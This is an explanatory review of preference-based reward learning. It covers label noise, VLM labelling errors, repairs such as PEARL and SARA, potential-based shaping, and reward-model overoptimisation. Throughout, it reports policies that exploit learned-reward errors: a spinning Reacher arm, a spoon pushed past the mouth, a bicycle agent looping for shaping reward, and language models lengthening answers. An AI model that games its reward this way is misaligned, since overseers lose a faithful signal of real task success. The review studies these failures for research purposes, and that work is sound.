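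The random choices produced few wrong labels (2.7% of 7,140 pairs and 2.9% of 52,326) because most pairs of whole trajectories have very different returns. The larger dataset gave worse policies than the smaller one. It consists of all the pairs that can be formed from just 324 trajectories, so it has many more labels but relatively little new behaviour. The extra labels may average out random errors, but they can't correct the reward in states that none of the trajectories contain.

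Tien and colleagues computed the EPIC distance between the learned rewards and the true reward to see where the learned rewards went wrong. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent. They did this for Feeding, a simulated task in which a robot arm brings food to a person's mouth, and averaged the distances over three seeds.

| Labels | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on data from policy training |
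|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Random choice with β = 1 | 0.136 | 0.164 |

Tien and colleagues found that the reward trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward on its training data, but further from it on the states and actions encountered during policy training. They conclude that label noise makes the learned reward generalise badly.

The differences are small, however. Converting the distances back to correlations gives 0.95 and 0.96 on the training data, and 0.97 and 0.95 on the policy's data. Differences this small can't explain a large drop in performance by themselves. The drop might still come from the reward, because an average over many states can miss a serious error in the few that a policy learns to reach.

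Tien and colleagues also estimated how far policy training moved away from the reward model's training data, again with mixed results. Noise increased this shift in three of four comparisons. The largest increase, from 4.7 to 13.2, was in Feeding when the reward model's input included irrelevant features such as joint angles. Noise slightly reduced the shift on Reacher with the large dataset.

The threshold may explain why skipping pairs hurt in these experiments but helped on Quadruped. The Skip labeller in B-Pref discards a pair only if both segments earn less than 10% of the current policy's average for a segment of that length, and it labels new behaviour as the policy improves. Tien and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset, so discarding pairs of bad trajectories permanently removes information about how bad attempts differ, and a new policy mostly makes such attempts.

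### Where a VLM's errors fall

A VLM mislabels image pairs most often when the two images show similar task progress. Wang and colleagues sorted pairs into ten groups by their difference in progress, and both wrong labels and answers that chose neither image became rarer as the difference grew. The trend was clearest for balancing a pole, opening a drawer and pushing a ball. In all seven tasks, the VLM gave more correct labels than wrong ones.

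Errors that become rarer as the difference in progress grows are much less harmful than flips at a constant rate, because they resemble what the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Suppose a VLM is right in 57% of comparisons between drawer positions 1 cm apart, and in 95% of comparisons between positions 10 cm apart. The fitted reward differences are about 0.3 and 3. Ten 1 cm differences therefore add up to one 10 cm difference, and a single reward that rises steadily with distance fits both sets of labels.

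Learning the small steps takes many labels. It takes nearly 200 to distinguish a label accuracy of 57% from a coin toss by two standard errors, but only a handful when the accuracy is 95%. A network needs fewer than 200 for each neighbouring pair because it shares what it learns between similar images. Still, RL-VLM-F seldom compares neighbours, so chance errors in a few labels could cause many of the dips in its reward curves.

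Discarding the pairs for which the VLM gives no preference probably adds to the noise. Those pairs are useful because they suggest that the two images deserve similar rewards. Treating them as ties, as B-Pref's Equal labeller does, would make the two learned rewards more similar. But a VLM may also give no preference because it fails to detect a difference, so ties could flatten the reward where progress is hard to see.

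Choosing informative pairs could lead to more wrong labels when a VLM does the labeling. On Quadruped, Lee and colleagues got better policies when they chose pairs on which copies of the reward model disagreed, even though more of these pairs were ties. But they used a program that could label such pairs correctly. A VLM would have to label more of the close pairs, on which it errs most.

Errors on close pairs can also be systematic. In the robot benchmark of Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol compared consecutive frames and recognised only about 36% of the steps at which the task went backwards. If it gives the wrong order in the other 64%, a reward model fitted to these labels would score the later frame about 0.6 higher than the earlier one after a setback. In that test, the VLM's input showed which frame came later, whereas RL-VLM-F draws its pairs at random, so they don't carry this cue.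 Hiding the order of the frames should turn a bias towards the later one into random error, which is easier to correct.

### Repairs for noisy labels

One approach lets the reward model express uncertainty. *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) is a method for training robots on new tasks without collecting new labels. It matches trajectories from an old task, such as pressing a button, to trajectories from a new one, such as opening a window, and copies the preferences across. On average, only 75% of the copied labels were correct.

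To cope with the errors, their reward model outputs a mean r̂ and a standard deviation σ for each step instead of a single number. Training works as follows:

1. The model predicts each label from the means and computes the usual cross-entropy loss.
2. It also draws random rewards r̂ + σz, where z is standard normal noise, and computes the same loss for these samples.
3. It adds the second loss to the first with a small weight, usually 0.1.
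4. A further penalty applies when σ gets too small. Otherwise the model could reduce the second loss simply by shrinking σ to zero.

With the copied labels, the distributional model raised the average success rate over ten pairs of tasks from about 71% to 78%. The ordinary model reached 84% with correct labels, so the distributional model recovered about half of the success lost to the copied labels. It helped in all ten pairs, but most of the gain came from four of them. In one, closing a door, success rose from 60% to 78%, with standard deviations across five seeds of 49 and 30 points respectively. Liu and colleagues also flipped 10%, 20% and 30% of correct labels at random on three tasks, and the distributional model did clearly better at the higher noise levels.

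A more direct approach is to filter out suspect labels. A wrongly labelled pair usually contradicts what the model has learned from the others, so its loss is high. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) tests a filter that ignores the pairs with the highest loss in each training step. The ignored share grows from zero to 30%, which gives the model time to learn the general pattern first. The paper also describes RIME, a similar 2024 method by Cheng and colleagues, which filters out labels that differ too much from the model's prediction. RIME's threshold changes over time, and the method relies on new labels arriving as the policy trains. PrefVLM, discussed earlier, goes further and reverses labels that strongly contradict the prediction.

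Filters that discard high-loss labels work only if most labels are right. If a VLM usually prefers the better-lit image, the few labels that correctly favour a darker image showing more progress have the highest loss, so the filter discards them. A filter can also discard correct labels for rare events, such as a recovery from a drop, because the reward model has not yet learned them.

Rajaram and colleagues' own method, SARA, puts all the winning segments in one group and all the losing segments in another, instead of comparing segments in pairs. A neural network turns random subsets of each group into vectors, and training pulls the vectors for winning subsets together and pushes them away from those for losing subsets. A mislabelled segment has limited influence because it is one member of a subset that changes each round. Once trained, the network produces one vector for the whole winning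 group. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector for the attempt so far.

Breaking up the pairs discards the record of which segment each one was compared with, so a segment that beat a terrible one joins the same group as a segment that beat a good one. SARA relies on the winning group being better on the whole.

The table shows the published scores averaged over six datasets of simulated walking, hopping and kitchen tasks. The experiments used 100 to 500 labelled pairs per dataset, and the policies learned from fixed recordings. For the second column, Rajaram and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels that weren't ties.

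| Method | Original human labels | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer, a Bradley–Terry reward model | 76.8 | 67.0 |
| The same with filtering | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| DPPO, which has no reward model | 69.5 | 55.3 |
| SARA | 77.8 | 77.7 |

SARA's scores barely changed when labels were flipped. Filtering recovered some of the loss from flipped labels but lowered scores slightly when no labels were flipped. Rajaram and colleagues report that, with flipped labels, SARA scored 31% higher than the alternatives on average. Much of that gap comes from DPPO, which collapsed on one hopping dataset. SARA's average gain over the filtered model is about 11%, and many of the individual scores have standard deviations above 15 points.

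These tests may also be too easy. A policy trained on the true reward averaged only 76.2 on the same datasets, slightly below SARA, so the scores probably depend heavily on the recordings and the learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues also trained their policies on fixed recordings. A policy that makes no new attempts has fewer chances to reach states where a noisy reward is badly wrong, so neither study shows that its repair prevents the failures that Tien and colleagues found.

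Capping the loss, as the 2026 method Soft-TAC does, also limits the influence of wrong labels. But wrong labels are not always the main problem. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a separate reward model for each of twelve simulated users who preferred different running styles. Under ordinary training, the users' average satisfaction in four test settings was 0.25, both with perfect labels and with noise modelled on B-Pref. Their method, CurriPO, starts training for one user from a policy already trained for another. It raised satisfaction to 0.38 with perfect labels and 0.36 with noisy ones. In these tasks, a better starting policy evidently mattered more than cleaner labels.

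### Does scripted noise resemble human error?

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated labellers may not individually model a real person exactly. They changed one trait at a time to isolate its effect, but a real labeller might simultaneously be short-sighted, careless and inclined to call ties.

The rate of human error is uncertain. Rajaram and colleagues cite research on language models that puts it between 5% and 38%, and puts disagreement between labellers at about 25%. The error rate is hard to infer from disagreement. If two people each flip labels independently at a rate e, they disagree on 2e(1 − e) of pairs, so 25% disagreement implies an error rate of about 15%. But people who want different things could disagree just as often without making any mistakes.

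The annotator in Merk and colleagues' drone study disagreed with the hand-written reward on 39% of the untied pairs, probably because the reward missed qualities that the annotator valued. Flipping 39% of labels at random would reproduce this rate but not its likely cause. Averaging many labels that differ for this reason would not bring the learned reward closer to the hand-written one, and the annotator would not want that result, since the hand-written reward leaves those qualities out.

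Pooling labels from people with different priorities can produce preferences that no reward function fits. Suppose one person ranks three attempts A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can match all three majorities, because A would need a higher reward than itself. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three attempts the same reward. With a finite sample, a few extra labels from one person would break the tie and determine what the policy learns.

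*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by dropping the reward model. Its method samples several attempts from the current policy, compares them with one another, and rewards each attempt by the share of comparisons it wins. When preferences are circular, this produces a policy that mixes several behaviours, so that no alternative beats it more than half the time on average. When labels were simply flipped at random, the method did about as well as learning a reward model, so its advantage is in handling real disagreement. It still needs comparisons throughout training, either from people or from a model that predicts their choices.

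Human errors probably also depend on the pair. People should find close pairs harder, as a VLM does, and may repeatedly misjudge the same event if the camera hides it. Among B-Pref's labellers, Stoc imitates the difficulty with close pairs, but none imitates the repeated misjudgements. Rajaram and colleagues flipped human labels, which adds random errors to whatever errors people had already made, so their test measures only resistance to the added flips.

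In one hopping dataset, some segments that people preferred earned little true reward, which hints at real labelling errors. SARA's network placed these segments far from both the winning and the losing group, so such outliers could help researchers find labels worth checking. A more direct test would be to have several people label the same pairs more than once. Researchers could then model errors that vary between repetitions as noise, but a person's stable disagreements with the true reward would need a different explanation.

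## When does a false peak in the reward trap the agent?

A false peak is a state or behaviour that the learned reward scores higher than its surroundings even though the task is no further along there. Wrong labels can produce one, and so can behaviour unlike anything in the training data. The agent searches for a policy with a high expected return, so a false peak is often harmless even if it looks like a trap on a plot of the reward. It traps the agent if staying there gives the highest return, or if the policy reaches a local optimum there, where every small change to the policy lowers the return even though a very different policy would do better.

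### A dip that is worth crossing

Suppose a robot opening a drawer passes through three states. The reward model scores the half-open drawer at 0.5. When the drawer is further out, the arm hides it from the camera, and the score drops to 0.4. The fully open drawer scores 0.9. The robot starts with the drawer half open, its reward at each step is the score of the state it arrives in, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

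If the attempt continues after success, the robot can go on collecting 0.9 per step for holding the drawer open. The two options are worth:

- staying: 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.0
- crossing the dip: 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.5

The reward curve has a peak where the drawer is half open, but the best policy doesn't stop there. For the same reason, brief dips like those in RL-VLM-F's curves can be harmless.

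With these scores, crossing the dip has a higher discounted return than staying if the dip lasts up to 15 steps. If it lasts longer, the high reward comes so late that staying has the higher return. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 160 steps.

Even a narrow dip can trap a policy in a local optimum. Suppose the robot has learned to stay at the half-open position, and when it enters the dip, it keeps pulling with probability y and otherwise turns back. A trip into the dip is worth 4.9 + 3.6y on average, which exceeds the 5.0 for staying only if y is above about 3%. Below that, entering the dip slightly more often lowers the policy's return, even though going all the way is worth 8.5.

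An untrained policy would probably keep pulling more often than that, so a one-step dip is unlikely to stop it. But if the robot needs ten forward moves in a row to cross the dip and makes each with probability one half, it will succeed in only about 1 in 1,000 tries. An agent may therefore never explore past a dip, even when crossing it would earn more reward.

### Waiting short of the goal

Many tasks end as soon as the agent succeeds. In that case, crossing the dip gives a return of 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.21, while staying still gives 5.0, so the robot waits with the drawer half open. Better exploration won't help because waiting is the best policy under this reward.

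The same thing happens with a reward that rises steadily, so the dip isn't the cause. If the middle state scored 0.7 instead of 0.4, finishing would be worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.51, but stopping in the middle state would be worth 7.0. The robot would open the drawer most of the way and then wait, so even a reward model that tracks progress perfectly can train a policy that never finishes.

A bonus for success can solve this problem, but it has to be large. In the steadily rising example it must exceed 6.1, and with γ = 0.99 it must exceed 69. Subtracting 1 from every score is another option. The robot then receives −0.3 for each step it waits in the middle state, so it does better by finishing. But comparisons between segments of equal length don't determine this constant, so whether the robot finishes or waits can depend on how the experimenter normalises the reward.

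### Paying for changes in the score

Potential-based shaping, the method used with Event2Reward, adds the discounted change in the learned score to a task reward, such as 1 for success:

reward = task reward + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state).

Here the potential Φ is the learned score, except that it is zero when the attempt ends. In the original drawer example, entering the dip now gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.14, and opening the drawer fully gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Crossing the dip therefore gives a return of −0.14 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.4. Staying at the false peak gives −0.05 per step, or −0.5 in total.

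| Reward in the drawer example | Crossing | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Score paid at each step, attempt continues after success | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Score paid at each step, success ends the attempt | 1.21 | 5.0 |
| Task reward plus shaping, success ends the attempt | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| Task reward alone, success ends the attempt | 0.9 | 0 |

With shaping, the gap between crossing and staying is 0.9, the same as with the task reward alone. The score of every state along the way is added to the return when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and the discount makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. Only the score of the starting state remains, which lowers every policy's return by the same 0.5.

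An agent that stays where it is loses (1 − γ)Φ in reward per step. *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss as a mild penalty for language agents that take steps without advancing the task. The potential Φ comes from a pretrained model that judges, without training on preference labels, which of several milestones the agent has reached.

### The theorem and its conditions

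Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form does not change which policies are optimal. They also proved that, if nothing more is known about the task, no other form of shaping reward based on states and actions gives this guarantee.

They trace some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that lack this form. In 1998, for example, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent extra reward while it learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and it rode in a loop to collect that reward repeatedly. If the drawer robot were rewarded for rises in the score but not penalized for falls, it could similarly move back and forth between the half-open position and the dip, gaining 0.1 each time it returned from the dip. With potential-based shaping, the robot loses 0.095 on one such round trip, exactly as much as it would by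 waiting for two steps.

The theorem doesn't require the potential to be accurate. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential can also change during training, which is useful when a reward model keeps learning from new labels. But two of the theorem's conditions are easy to violate.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) point out in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that the potential must be zero in every state that ends an attempt, including failures. Suppose the robot can also jam the drawer, which ends the attempt without any task reward, and the reward model mistakenly scores the last image 0.9. If the experimenter uses that score as the potential, jamming the drawer at once is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, while waiting is worth −0.5. The robot would prefer to jam the drawer, although neither earns any task reward. Setting the final potential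 to zero makes both worth −0.5.

The agent and the shaping reward must also use the same discount factor. Suppose a robot in a state that scores 0.2 can step to a false peak of 0.9 and stay there, or reach the goal in two steps through another state that scores 0.2. If both discount factors are 0.9, the peak is worth −0.2 and the goal 0.7. If the agent's factor is 0.45 and the shaping reward's is still 0.9, the peak is worth 0.54 and the goal only 0.34, so the agent again prefers to stay at the peak.

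Zhao and colleagues deliberately allow such a mismatch. They multiply the agent's discount factor by a number ρ between 0 and 1, so its return depends on when progress happens. For ρ below 1, the scores along the way no longer cancel. In every configuration they tested, their agents still succeeded more often than agents trained only on final outcomes, so losing the guarantee is not necessarily harmful in practice.

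### What shaping leaves unsolved

Shaping can't replace the task reward. In the drawer example, without the reward of 1 for success, every policy is worth −0.5, including crossing and staying. Some sensor, program or person therefore has to recognise success. This seriously limits preference learning, because people often use it when they have no reward function for the task.

The theorem also doesn't cover how quickly an agent finds the best policy. Stepping into the dip still gives a reward of −0.14, compared with −0.05 for staying, so an agent that hasn't yet seen the goal has a reason to avoid the dip. This can slow learning, which may explain why shaping with Robometer's score backfired in one of the comparisons by Nie and colleagues.

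Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why potential-based shaping affects learning but not which policy is optimal. For several reinforcement learning algorithms, initializing the Q estimates to the potential produces the same updates as adding the shaping reward. A potential therefore acts like a first guess about which states are promising, and experience can correct it.

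The best first guess for each state is its true value, the return an optimal policy would get from there. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) explain why this value makes a good potential. For the drawer, the true value is 0.9 at the half-open position and 1.0 in the dip. With this potential, each step towards the goal gives a reward of 0 and each step of waiting gives −0.09, so the robot can choose correctly by looking only one step ahead. The more closely a learned score resembles the true value, the easier it makes exploration.

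### A preference-learned reward as the potential

Müller and Kudenko tested shaping with a score r learned from a VLM's preferences between images, as in RL-VLM-F. They used Φ = 0.9 × σ(r) as the potential, where σ is the logistic function, which keeps Φ between 0 and 0.9. If success ends the attempt, the reward for the final step is then at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. A larger potential would not change the best policy, but it could make the final step look like a punishment to an agent still learning.

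They compared this method with adding RL-VLM-F's learned reward directly to the task reward. They trained each method five times per task and scored it by its discounted return under the task reward alone.

On five tasks in two simulators, agents learned faster with shaping than with the task reward alone. Adding the learned reward directly worked about as well as shaping for opening a window and a microwave. But it interfered with learning to press a button, turn a stove knob and flip a light switch, where the policies could settle on poor behaviour.

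Müller and Kudenko blame wrong labels that created false incentives. It is less clear whether the agents had found the best policy under the combined reward or were stuck in a local optimum. Attempts had a fixed length, and the task reward was 1 for every step at the goal. If the learned reward stayed between 0 and 1, as the published settings suggest, no false peak could give more reward per step than the goal. A false peak could still give more total reward if the goal was far away, but poor exploration is at least as plausible an explanation.

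The VLMs were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and their labels were poor. Between 55% and 70% of the labels were correct on four of these five tasks, and 75% were correct on the fifth, the microwave task. On two other tasks, opening a drawer and opening a door, about 48% were correct, slightly worse than always choosing the same position in the pair. On these two tasks, shaping still did slightly better than the task reward alone, but adding the learned reward directly did worse.

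To isolate the effect of label accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the VLM with a program that gave a chosen share of correct labels. They trained 20 door-opening policies at each level of accuracy. More accurate labels generally led to faster learning. When most labels were wrong, the policies tended to start out worse than those trained on the task reward alone. But even policies trained with every label wrong eventually learned the task, which is consistent with the theorem.

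More surprisingly, these policies ended up performing better than the ones trained without shaping. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a misleading potential can encourage exploration. This may be because, by Wiewiora's result, a positive potential acts like optimistic starting estimates, which make untried actions attractive until experience lowers those estimates. Some of the advantage may also have come from training on fresher data. Agents with the learned potential kept their latest 200,000 steps for training, while agents with only the task reward kept up to 1,000,000, though these settings may not have applied to the door experiment.

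Because success never ended an attempt, these experiments don't directly test whether shaping stops an agent from waiting short of the goal. The main support for that claim is still the theorem.

### Wrongly granted and wrongly withheld reward

When an agent collects the learned reward directly, rewarding the wrong behaviour may do more damage than failing to reward the right one. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with agents that follow written instructions in games. Its vision-language model rewards measured how similar an agent's behaviour was to the current instruction, and were not learned from preference labels. The study also used simulated reward models, built from the game's internal state, to control the errors.

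One simulated reward model left out a percentage of the correct rewards. Another gave all of them, but also gave a single reward of 0.1 at each location in some percentage of the map. The extra rewards lowered the agents' final scores more than the missing ones did. However, the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a map can have far more locations than rewarded subgoals.

A second experiment used three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the agent must find a key and leave through a locked door. All the agents in the table also received an exploration bonus for unfamiliar observations. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training.

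| Simulated instruction reward | Learning score | Agents that reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct | 0.608 | 100% |
| Small extra rewards near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Huang and colleagues treat the agent without instruction rewards as the case in which every such reward is wrongly withheld. This agent did almost as well as the agent with correct rewards, and much better than the agents with wrongly granted rewards. For example, an agent that had just fallen off a cliff could wrongly receive a small reward near a target.

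When agents could earn the rewards in any order, they kept heading for the door to collect the reward for the final instruction, although they had no key. Carrying out all the instructions would still have earned the most reward, so the best policy was unchanged. The agents were stuck in a local optimum, and even the exploration bonus rarely got them out.

The study's theory is weaker evidence. It shows that withheld rewards preserve an upper limit on how far a policy can fall short of the best one, while wrongly granted rewards can break that limit. But a higher limit doesn't prove that the actual shortfall is larger. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their long tasks with rare task rewards may exaggerate the harm, and that rewarding partly correct behaviour can sometimes help exploration.

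One remedy is to reward the agent only once per instruction, and only if the similarity exceeds a threshold set so that about 90% of correct examples pass. The method also reduces the reward for instructions that the VLM frequently marks as completed. With one of the two VLM reward models, the remedy raised the score in a grid-world navigation task from 12.4 to 37.5, but lowered it from 9.4 to 8.0 in a survival game where agents have to repeat actions such as drinking.

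Rewarding each state only once also removes the reason to wait. If the drawer robot received each state's score only the first time it reached that state, staying at the half-open position would add no reward, while finishing would still be worth 1.21.

It is unclear how far the difference between granted and withheld rewards carries over to reward models learned from preferences. In these games, zero means "no reward", and an agent that reaches the goal still gets the task reward. A preference-learned reward has no meaningful zero and is often used without a task reward, so underrating the goal can be as harmful as overrating another state. If the attempt continues after success and the model scores the open drawer 0.4 instead of 0.9, crossing is worth 4.0 and staying is worth 5.0, so the robot stays at the half-open position even though the model never overrated it.

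## Why can an accurate reward model train a policy that fails the task?

In three cases in Tien and colleagues' main experiment, including the spinning arm in Reacher, an accurate reward model gave its highest scores to behaviour that failed the task. All the labels in this experiment were correct.

### Three tasks with perfect labels

To collect varied behaviour, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A program labelled all 52,326 pairs of the resulting 324 trajectories. The test set contained 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories. Besides Reacher and Feeding, they tested Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a spot on a person's arm. The reward model's input included everything the true reward depends on.

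| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | Learned reward's score for the first policy | Learned reward's score for the second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

The first policy trained on the learned reward and the second on the true reward. In all three tasks, including Reacher, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher, which rules out a failure of policy training.

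This check can also show that the reward model is not at fault. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, a policy trained on a reward model fitted to 52,326 pairs succeeded in only 33% of attempts, compared with 86% for the expert. But the expert still scored higher on the learned reward, with 816 against the policy's 191. The fault was in policy training, since a policy can learn too slowly even from an accurate reward. With only 780 pairs, the learned reward was higher for the worse runner. Tien and colleagues think HalfCheetah is easier because its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives directly.

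### What the reward models had learned

Tien and colleagues measured how much the learned reward changed with each of its inputs over the course of an attempt. In Reacher, it rose slightly with joint speed, because fast states in the training data happened to earn a little more true reward. This small error has little effect on the test pairs. If the reward adds 0.1 per unit of speed, an arm moving at speed 2 gains only 0.2, but an arm spinning at speed 100, faster than any in the training data, gains 10.

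In the Feeding task, the reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Suppose the spoon's position is −30 when it is 30 cm in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and +10 when it is 10 cm past it. The correct reward for distance is −|position|, which is highest at the mouth. A reward equal to the position has the same values in front of the mouth but keeps rising past it. Most training trajectories approached from the front, so the comparisons hardly distinguished the two rewards. The policy learned to move the spoon towards the back of the head. It still succeeded in 60.3% of attempts, perhaps because the spoon often passed close to the mouth on the way.

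The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the tool near the itch. Its reward model gave too much weight to two of the arm's joint movements and also used a signed distance. The true reward for scratching depends on more than distance. The tool has to touch the target, the point of contact has to move by a minimum distance, and the force has to stay below a limit. The reward model's inputs already contained the information needed to detect a scratch, but the network had not learned to combine it. When Tien and colleagues added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched, the policy improved drastically.

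### Irrelevant and hidden inputs

An obvious remedy for the spinning arm is to remove inputs that don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, so joint angles and joint speeds are irrelevant. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs, the policy did much better, and its performance got worse almost linearly as they put more of them back. Accuracy on held-out pairs also rose with the inputs removed, but the rise was small and gave little indication of how much the policy would improve.

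The same remedy did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward model needs.

Removing too much information from the reward model's input is worse. In another Feeding experiment, the reward model received the spoon's position but no information about the food. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model had all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without receiving any information about the food, so a reward model may need information that the policy doesn't.

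The 97.3% is hard to reconcile with the 60.3% in the main experiment, where the reward model also had all the relevant inputs. The difference suggests that results vary a lot between training runs or settings. Even so, 4.0% is far below both figures.

Comparing the learned reward with the true reward would have shown a problem here. The EPIC distance between them on the training data was 0.684 without the food inputs and 0.165 with them. A distance of 0.684 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06.

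EPIC distance on the training data did not predict which size of network would be more accurate on the states that policies reached during their own training. The larger network was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210, versus 0.233 for the smaller one) but farther from it on the states the policies reached (0.707 versus 0.598). Between the two sets of states, the larger network's correlation with the true reward fell from 0.91 to zero. Larger reward models also didn't reliably produce better policies. Results improved steadily with network size only on Feeding with the largest dataset.

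### Why optimisation finds the errors

When a reward model underrates a bad behaviour, the policy still avoids it, but the policy learns the behaviour if the model overrates it enough. Policy training therefore acts like a search for the behaviours that the model overrates most.

A policy can fail the task even when its reward model has a low average error, because that average is measured on the behaviour in the training data and the policy can behave differently. Suppose a reward model is exactly right except in one state, where its reward is 100 too high, and this state accounts for one in 10,000 training steps. The average error is only 0.01 per step, but a policy that stays in that state collects 100 too much at every step.

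*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri and colleagues, 2025) for the result that low prediction error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret after optimisation. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses by training on an imperfect reward.

### Accuracy and regret in language models

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well accuracy predicts this loss. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, which gave 90 pairs with a known "true" reward.

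They then optimised a language model's answers in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the language model itself. For each combination, they calculated

share of gain kept = (true reward after training on the learned reward − initial true reward) / (true reward after training on the true reward − initial true reward).

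Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-n sampling and 0.64 for PPO, so it accounts for about 57% of the variation in the first case and 41% in the second. Accuracy is useful, but reward models with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

The experiment may make accuracy look more useful than it is. Its reward models differed mainly in how many labels were flipped, whereas reward models in practice also differ in their inputs, data and architecture. Each of the ten models also appears in many combinations, so the 90 results are not independent.

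For PPO, accuracy on the test pairs predicted the outcome best when each pair contained a very good answer and a middling one. For best-of-n, pairs of a middling and a poor answer predicted it better. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimises more aggressively and so produces more answers near the top of the scale, where the reward model's errors matter most. Liang and colleagues similarly argue that, for robots, a reward has to be more faithful when a policy optimises it harder.

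Accuracy would be enough if errors were simply independent, normally distributed noise added to a normally distributed true reward. In that case,

share of the score gain that is real = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5)).

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in the learned reward would be real, and at 90% accuracy, about 90% would be. The true reward would always rise with the learned reward, but more slowly. Wen and colleagues found, however, that some reward models produced a clear decline in true reward under heavy optimisation, while others of similar accuracy produced almost none.

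### How true reward rises and then falls

The decline in true reward under continued optimisation is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure it carefully in language models. Human labels are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from 90,000 of them.

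Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the true reward follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

The coefficient α describes the initial gain in true reward, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5, the whole gain is gone. The learned reward keeps rising throughout, so watching it would not reveal the decline.

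Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at almost the same divergence, contrary to the expectation that a more capable policy would exploit the errors sooner.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to behaviour outside the training data; independent noise in the reward model can't explain it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The policy then keeps making its answers longer after length stops helping. The Feeding policy made the same kind of mistake when it moved the spoon past the mouth.

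*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in direct alignment methods, which train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' results, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not stop overoptimisation and might have made it worse, so removing one known bias may not be enough.

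Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In their idealised model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons contain information about at most 2M answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. If the KL divergence is at most K, the expected gain in true reward is at most

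σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The logarithm appears because the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only 37%. Once K reaches roughly ln(pM), more optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

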